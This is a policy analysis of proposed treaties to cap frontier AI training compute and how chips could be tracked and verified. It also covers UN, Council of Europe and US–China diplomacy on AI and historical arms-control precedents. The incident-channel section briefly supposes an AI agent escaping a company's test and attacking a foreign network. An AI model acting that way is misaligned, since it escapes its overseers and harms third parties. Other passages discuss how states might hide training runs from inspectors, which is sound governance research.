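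States could also destroy chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a country that later broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers decided against this option because the world would lose uses of AI that they consider safe.

Their main answer to the objection that a cap sacrifices the benefits of AI is that people could keep using existing models. Research on narrow applications such as drug discovery could also continue. They accept that the world would miss out on any benefits of better general models, and that the United States would give up its lead. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but a government that thinks the chance is tiny would see mainly the drawbacks of a cap.

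### How better algorithms erode a cap

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP permits models that would have taken *C* × *gᵗ* FLOP when states signed the treaty. The table applies this formula to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after signing | Worth of the same cap, 3× a year | Worth of the same cap, 6× a year | Cap that would hold capability steady, 3× a year | Cap that would hold capability steady, 6× a year |
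|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as much | 6 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer who stays within the cap could after three years build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the figure is 2.2 × 10²⁶. To hold capability steady for three years in the faster case, the parties would have to lower the cap to less than half the level at which the MIRI draft now begins monitoring.

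Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, citing a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the sixfold case is slightly above that range. Over three years, the interval implies that the compute allowed under an unchanged cap would become 6 to almost 150 times as effective.

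The real uncertainty is larger, partly because progress comes unevenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Past rates also come from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies might put more effort into efficiency because they would have no other way to compete, or they might progress more slowly because they could not test ideas in large training runs. Some recent models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

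Efficiency gains would also make cheating easier. If the cluster size that inspectors need to watch falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 16 H100 chips would shrink to a fifth of one chip after four years. MIRI says that is about the power of a home computer, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor home computers.

They therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call this "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations.

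The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But millions of people have basic AI skills, and a handful of them might escape notice if they worked on a method that needed few chips.

A research ban could also conflict with constitutional limits. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A 1979 lawsuit to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works could have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

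Governments could use the draft treaty's chip registers and lists of researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument holds only if such a system can be built fairly soon and can be controlled. Anyone who doubts either would see the draft as accepting certain surveillance to guard against a speculative danger. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting officials' powers to narrow purposes and publishing how officials use them, which would help in countries where courts can enforce those limits.

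### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft requires each party to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Parties update it every 90 days. Companies still own their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are if they accept monitoring, while owners of small clusters may have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely.

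New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. But China is building its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small clusters. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the 10²⁴ cap and which methods would help foreign governments find the cluster.

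| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach the cap | Most useful methods | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, monitoring of smuggling, whistleblowers | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | The same | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, monitoring of smuggling, whistleblowers | Year 2 |

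Article V of the draft gives parties 120 days to register all these clusters, which conflicts with the two years that its appendix allows for the smallest.

Hidden training is a realistic worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and by their figures 1,000 of them could train a model at the cap in under two weeks. A few dozen hidden chips couldn't train a much larger model in a reasonable time, but tens of thousands could, and foreign governments would depend on satellites, sales records and informants to detect a state hiding that many.

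Informants could be valuable because a secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers. The draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting violations, and requires parties to offer them and their families asylum. Parties also promise not to punish informants, but a government determined to cheat would probably ignore that promise.

The draft takes the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it requires the whole council to consent to them, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would also run their own checks using their intelligence agencies and would receive everything the technical body learns, but neither could force the other to admit inspectors to a suspected hidden data centre.

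### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors locate a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore permit only slow connections between chips. They could also measure power use and repeat some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match.

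Some verification methods are usable now, because governments already have satellites, customs records and police powers, and can require companies to report chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally controls built into the chips. Current chips could not resist tampering by a state. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure controls would take another two to five years to develop, and they described verification research in general as at an early stage.

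Until better verification methods exist, the draft's crude fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. This would let verification begin before the technology is ready, but companies would lose the use of those chips, and military and intelligence agencies might refuse to open their data centres. The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. This could make the treaty easier to sign, but each side would be suspicious of the other's sensitive sites.

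Checking compliance also gets harder as models improve. If a finished model can do AI research, inspectors have to find out what it is being used for, because running it could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but stronger models have appeared since. In the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still considered the plan technically sufficient "if implemented today" but warned that further advances could make it less effective.

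### States outside the treaty and states that leave

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore includes measures to stop non-members as well. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence.

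As a last resort, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging by cyberattack, seizing chips and launching military strikes on data centres. Parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, and the council reviews each one. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly deters cheating and makes abuse easier to identify.

The article has a weak legal basis against states that have not joined the treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. Its precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which show that states carry out such strikes but do not establish that they are legal. A state could also strike by mistake, because a data centre looks much the same from the air whatever its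 chips are being used for.

Under the MIRI draft, a party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters within that period, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Finke's four-month notice period is instead meant to free members in time to compete with an outsider. The MIRI rule could be effective against a small state, but a superpower that had decided to resume development would be very unlikely to give up its data centres first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

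### A gradual start

Because neither the United States nor China was ready for such a treaty in 2025, Scher and colleagues sketch a path towards it. The two countries would first pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and would begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate the cap and test ways of checking compliance, and other countries would begin to take on commitments at that stage. The full treaty would come next, followed by work on making superintelligence safe.

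Early steps like these require little of governments and would give each side practice in verifying the other's reports. But they leave training unrestricted, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay lets chips spread more widely and may make monitoring impossible. Governments would have to move through the early stages quickly for the final cap to have much effect.

### Raising or lifting the cap

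The conditions for ending a cap affect whether states will accept it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their cap after years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and the creation of a cautious global AI project. The draft's articles include none of these conditions, so the council could raise the cap for any reason both members agreed on.

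Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties and found none that specified at what point it would have achieved its goal and would end. The paper judges possible conditions for relaxing a treaty by four criteria. Accuracy, which Finke considers most important, means that the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. Sovereignty comes next and means that states are free to change course. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met, and precedent means that similar conditions have worked before.

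| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
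| A new organisation specifies the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States have created a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

The medium accuracy rating in the incidents row seems too high. As Finke points out, a period with few incidents under a cap is weak evidence of what stronger models would do without one, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

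Progress in safety research scores best on accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed the cap too early.

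Finke therefore recommends combining a five-year cap with conditions for relaxing it. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke's draft favours whichever party most wants to resume development, because that party can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to expire. The MIRI draft favours the more cautious side, since it has no end date and either council member can veto an increase. A government that distrusts its rival's motives may prefer Finke's draft because the rival cannot keep the cap in place indefinitely.

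Finke also discusses only raising the limit. Efficiency gains would weaken the cap over those five years, so the new organisation would also need the power to propose a lower one.

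## AI diplomacy at the UN and between the United States and China

Governments have not adopted any of these drafts. By early December 2026 they had agreed on a treaty about AI and human rights, set up a UN scientific panel and a forum for discussing AI, and opened a dialogue between the United States and China. None of these limits how capable an AI system may be.

### The Council of Europe's convention

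The first treaty devoted to AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, so no large AI power could block it by staying out.

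Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain about violations. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures".

The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size without the convention applying, as long as it did not make the model available for use.

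Article 16 comes closest to a limit. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied. The article also applies only to uses, such as a particular kind of surveillance, and does not limit how powerful the underlying model may be.

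### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

At the UN, agreement on AI was easier in 2024 than it has been since.

| Date | General Assembly text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on cooperation and access for developing countries | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Adopted without a vote |
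| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2; United States against, China in favour |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft on the panel and the dialogue, at committee stage | 79 to 57; United States against, China in favour |

More than 120 states co-sponsored or backed the American resolution, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). About 140 supported the Chinese resolution, which called on other countries to help developing countries gain access to AI (Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) cites it as a precedent for the Russian one). Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and neither text proposed a ceiling on AI, so governments could support both without giving up much.

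The resolution of August 2025 carried out a promise in the Global Digital Compact by creating a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and a dialogue among governments on how to govern it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the EU welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remained relevant. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China, said the group had been flexible but would not give up its core demands for help in building AI capacity and a real part in AI governance.

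The UN's scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI governance deal only with non-military AI. The panel reviews existing research and is not supposed to prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The panel could still be useful to a future treaty, as scientific reports were to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, although that protocol already had numerical limits that countries could tighten.

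Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel when the Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the American mission called the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how to govern AI. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that she also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Secretary-General António Guterres called the vote "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

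In 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. Its delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that objects to a panel of scientists on these grounds would presumably object much more strongly to an inspectorate.

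### The call for control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration on frontier AI. Støre said warnings from people at AI companies had prompted it, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

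The declaration asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but it does not say who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

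The declaration does not specify any thresholds or who would measure them. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, and the developer could continue while governments discussed what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly describes the declaration as non-binding. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, writes that the declaration calls for binding oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in it.

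The declaration's organisers avoided asking for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb wants the United States and China to join, and argues that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He would prefer a UN body similar to the IAEA, but left the form open because some governments have doubts about the UN. This probably made the declaration easier to sign, but neither the United States nor China signed it, nor did Britain, France, Italy or Poland.

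The comparison with the IAEA, which Støre also made, is more apt than the declaration's lack of any limit might suggest. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency's existing inspectors a much larger job. An AI institution could similarly start with standards and incident reports and later verify compliance with a cap. But the IAEA had American and Soviet support from the beginning.

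The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch also criticised the declaration, with its director, Matthias Spielkamp, saying that the real problem was governments losing control of companies, rather than a loss of control over the technology. Negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Such enforcement could start sooner than a treaty, but it would do less about Chinese developers, and existing laws against hacking punish what an AI system does without limiting its capabilities.

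A smaller step followed on 9 November, when Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore had signed the September declaration, and on 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, telling the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution that would set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and verify compliance, as the IAEA does. In his own speech, President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common international legal framework.

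Balakrishnan wanted testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when systems misbehave, but he did not want the convention to stop development. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make from frontier models. A limit on autonomous systems could, for example, forbid an AI agent from moving money without approval but still let its developer train a far more capable successor.

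His reasons for saying it is too late for a halt are stronger against one country stopping alone than against a joint halt. Rivalry makes each government afraid to stop alone, but the naval powers of 1921 were also rivals, and they agreed to stop building battleships together. Financial incentives are a more serious difference between the two cases. Governments were paying for the battleships, so stopping saved them money, whereas AI companies and their investors would lose expected profits.

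In the speech, Balakrishnan proposed starting with scientific cooperation, which governments could pursue while they still disagreed about rules. He did not offer a draft or a date for negotiations. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* lists a shared understanding of AI capabilities, comparable methods of testing, and rapid reporting of serious incidents across borders. These measures would help build a convention, and any limit based on capability would require comparable tests. The ozone convention began in much the same way, but with a target date for a protocol.

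### The vote of November 2026

On 24 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution about the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47, the same number it gives for a trade vote at the same meeting.

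The 13-paragraph draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and states and calls for wider access for developing countries. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar were among its supporters, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

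The United States opposed the draft, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had taken place. Britain objected to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as pretexts for delay and said Western states could not accept even a simple text.

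Some countries had narrower concerns. Mexico supported the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

The vote is a poor measure of support for limiting AI. Norway, Canada and Australia voted against the Russian draft, although they want an international body that can verify AI safety. Norway had helped lead the September declaration, and the other two had signed it. Many of the states that voted in favour want more AI, or at least more access to it. A cap that also restricted the sale of chips would conflict with that aim unless it offered them something in return, as the NPT did.

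The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Its approval would not bind any state to limit AI.

### The American and Chinese positions

At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the United States rejected global control of AI development and transferring responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

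The two governments had already set out competing plans in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, the United States promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. A few days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which his government wanted to base in Shanghai.

China's public position is closer to an international limit, but calling for restrictions does not commit it to a particular ceiling. An equal compute cap would appeal to China because it would stop the United States from extending its lead and let Chinese companies catch up to the same ceiling. But Balakrishnan told an audience in New York that China remembers missing the industrial revolution and the humiliation that followed, and has "absolutely no intention" of missing this one. A cap with inspectors would also expose Chinese data centres to foreigners,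 a much larger concession than voting for a UN resolution.

The American position is more consistent. Officials object to international control in principle, and Trump wants to preserve the American lead in AI. The prospects for a treaty depend on whether Washington would accept, in an agreement with China alone, controls that it rejects at the UN.

### The bilateral dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting, concerned one use of AI, created no means of verification, and left both countries free to develop any model they wanted.

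The next formal step came in September 2026, when the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

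An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese network, for instance, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline did not limit weapons, but the two governments agreed on the partial test ban a few weeks later. An incident channel also resembles an early stage of the path Scher and colleagues propose. It would not necessarily lead to a limit on AI, however, since governments can keep a hotline for decades without agreeing on anything else.

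Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Reports from the meeting described an understanding that people should keep control of military decisions, but no written statement included it. Without a text, it is unclear whether the understanding covers only nuclear weapons, as in Lima, or other military decisions too, and either government could later deny that it agreed to anything. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, so it may be more willing to accept such a principle in private talks with China than in a UN text.

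Other governments dislike being left out of such arrangements. Balakrishnan said that a lasting international approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not just those with the "most advanced models, the deepest pockets" or the most weapons. Cuba similarly said during the November vote that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting the rules. These states have a practical reason to object, because an AI incident can cross borders and states without frontier models would live with the consequences of whatever Washington and Beijing decided. But a stake in the rules need not include a veto, and none of these governments has said how much influence would be enough.

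The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and several middle powers, could offer a forum between the two tracks. Its leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December under an American presidency. Støre sees the UN as the place for broad discussion and the G7 and G20 as more focused forums. He wants Britain, which has not signed his declaration, to take up AI when its G20 presidency begins.

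## Whether multilateral duties stall without bilateral arrangements

If duties on all states stall until the leading powers settle terms between themselves, a UN convention on AI could achieve little before the United States and China reach a deal. In the strong version of this claim, a general duty never leads to a binding limit on the states that hold most of a technology unless those states first agree on the limit's main terms. One clear counterexample would refute this. In the weak version, a prior deal among those states only makes such a limit more likely. Testing this version requires comparing how often limits follow with and without a prior deal.

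A deal counts as "prior" here only if the leading powers agreed on the main terms among themselves, outside any wider negotiation, before other states accepted the treaty. The definition is strict because any treaty that binds two powers is also an agreement between them. Talks alone do not count. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries' AI dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms-control-style deal. Such a dialogue could continue for years without meeting the definition.

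### The cases compared

The years below run from the general duty to the signing of a limit, or to 2026 if there is none.

| Case | General duty | Prior deal between leading powers | Binding limit | Years | Verification | Main holders bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Hague resolution, 1899 (not binding) | Deal and treaty were the same | 1922 | 23 | Notices of new ships, outside observers | Yes, until 1936 |
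| Nuclear tests, except underground | UN resolutions after 1954 (not binding) | Deal and treaty were the same | 1963 | Up to 9 | Each side's own detectors | Yes, except France and China |
| All nuclear tests | Preamble of the 1963 treaty | None on a full ban | 1996, not in force | 33 | Monitoring stations, no inspections yet | No |
| Nuclear arsenals | NPT Article VI, 1968 | US–Soviet treaties from 1972 | None among all five powers | 58 | Satellites, later inspections, under the bilateral treaties | Two until February 2026, none now |
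| Nuclear weapons ban | NPT Article VI, 1968 | None | 2017 | 49 | Left for later | No |
| Biological weapons | None before the ban | Common US–Soviet text, 1971 | 1972 | – | None | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical weapons | BWC Article IX, 1972 | US–Soviet memorandum, 1989, and agreement, 1990 | 1993 | 21 | Declarations and inspections | Yes |
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | None | 1987 | 2 | Self-reporting, measurements of the air | Yes |
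| Climate, Kyoto | Framework convention, 1992 | None | 1997 | 5 | Reporting | Not the United States or China |
| Climate, Paris | Framework convention, 1992 | US–China announcement, 2014 | None, only self-set targets | 34 | Reporting | No |
| Fissile material | Negotiating mandate, 1995 | None on terms | None | 31 | None | No |
| Landmines | None before the ban | None | 1997 | – | Reports by parties | No |
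| Autonomous weapons | None, only talks since 2014 | None | None | – | None | No |

The main holders accepted a multilateral limit in five of these thirteen cases: battleships, the 1963 test ban, biological weapons, chemical weapons and ozone. In all but the ozone case, the leading powers had settled the main terms among themselves.

Chemical weapons are the best example of a multilateral duty stalling without a bilateral arrangement. The duty to negotiate produced no treaty for almost two decades, and then states finished the text about two years after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The 1963 test ban also fits the pattern, because three nuclear powers wrote it and more than a hundred states joined on their terms. But the ozone negotiations show that a bilateral settlement doesn't always have to come first. The United States and the European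 Community were still in dispute when the UN negotiations began, and they settled their differences during the talks.

A prior bilateral deal does not guarantee strong multilateral duties either. The American and Soviet limits on nuclear arsenals never led to a treaty with the other three nuclear-weapon states, and the last of those limits has lapsed. On climate, the bilateral announcement helped produce an agreement under which each country sets its own target. On biological weapons, a prior deal produced a ban within months, but the ban did not provide for inspectors.

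The weak version of the claim has more support. The main holders accepted a multilateral limit in four of the six cases where the leading powers settled terms first, compared with one of the other seven. If prior deals made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

This comparison overstates the support for the claim, however. For battleships and the 1963 test ban, the deal was the treaty, so neither could exist without the other. When the same powers failed to agree, as over cruisers in 1927 and nuclear tests from 1958 to 1962, there was no deal to count. Without the battleship and 1963 cases, the success rate is two out of four with a prior deal and one out of seven without, and chance would produce a gap that large about 28% of the time.

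### Two states or a few

Of the five limits that the main holders accepted, only the biological and chemical treaties followed a bilateral deal. Three powers wrote the 1963 test ban and five wrote the battleship treaty, although the three with the strongest navies agreed on the ratio between their fleets before negotiating with France and Italy.

A deal seems to need every state that holds enough of the technology to make restraint unsafe for the others. Two states were enough for chemical weapons because the United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks. The same two were enough for nuclear weapons until the United States decided that China's arsenal had grown too large to leave out.

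An AI agreement between two states might be enough only at first. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China both paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting limit would also need help from the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that print them, chiefly Taiwan and the Netherlands. Such an agreement seems closer to a small-group deal than a bilateral one, even if the United States and China write most of it.

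### Why coalitions stay small

Economists have a theoretical reason to expect small coalitions. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models states that each decide whether to restrain themselves, for example by cutting pollution. In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *z* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *bz* − *c*, and each of the others gets *bz*. No state restrains itself alone, because *c* is larger than *b*. The members of a treaty decide together, and they restrain themselves only if there are more than *c*/*b* of them. The size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*.

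Suppose there are ten states, and each one that exercises restraint loses 10 but gives every state a benefit of 4. Since 10/4 is 2.5, the coalition has three members.

| States showing restraint | Each of them gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

If one of the three states left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 2, so none of the three leaves. A fourth state would get 6 by joining but gets 12 by staying out, so it does not join. The ten states together get 90, but they would get 300 if all of them showed restraint.

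They cannot reach 300 because a large coalition has no credible way to punish a state that leaves. If one of ten left, the other nine would still get 26 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, and the leaver knows this. Barrett requires that a punishment be worth carrying out for the states that impose it, since they can always renegotiate. Under this requirement, a treaty can hold nearly every state only when each gains little. If restraint costs a state 149 and gives every state 1, a treaty needs 150 members, and each gains just 1.

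The model therefore supports small groups, but not specifically pairs. Two states are enough only if the benefit to each is more than half the cost. The model also seems to predict smaller treaties than governments sign. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average and that more than three-quarters have over five. Either these agreements require little of their members, or something outside the model keeps members from leaving.

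Barrett argues that the ozone protocol succeeded because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other did, and because the threat of trade sanctions, which the Kyoto Protocol lacked, deterred other states from staying out of the treaty.

### Why a race is different

In Barrett's model, one state's restraint benefits every other state, and nobody can exclude an outsider from that benefit. But in a race for advantage, a state that holds back may give its rival a lead. It also matters which states hold back, because restraint by three states that were never in the race would change nothing.

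*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns illustrative payoffs to two states that can race to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, neither state would want to race if it were sure the other would hold back, so the obstacle is a lack of trust, which verification could remedy. But this result depends heavily on the 3, which reflects a belief that winning a race would be dangerous. A government that valued winning at 7 would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

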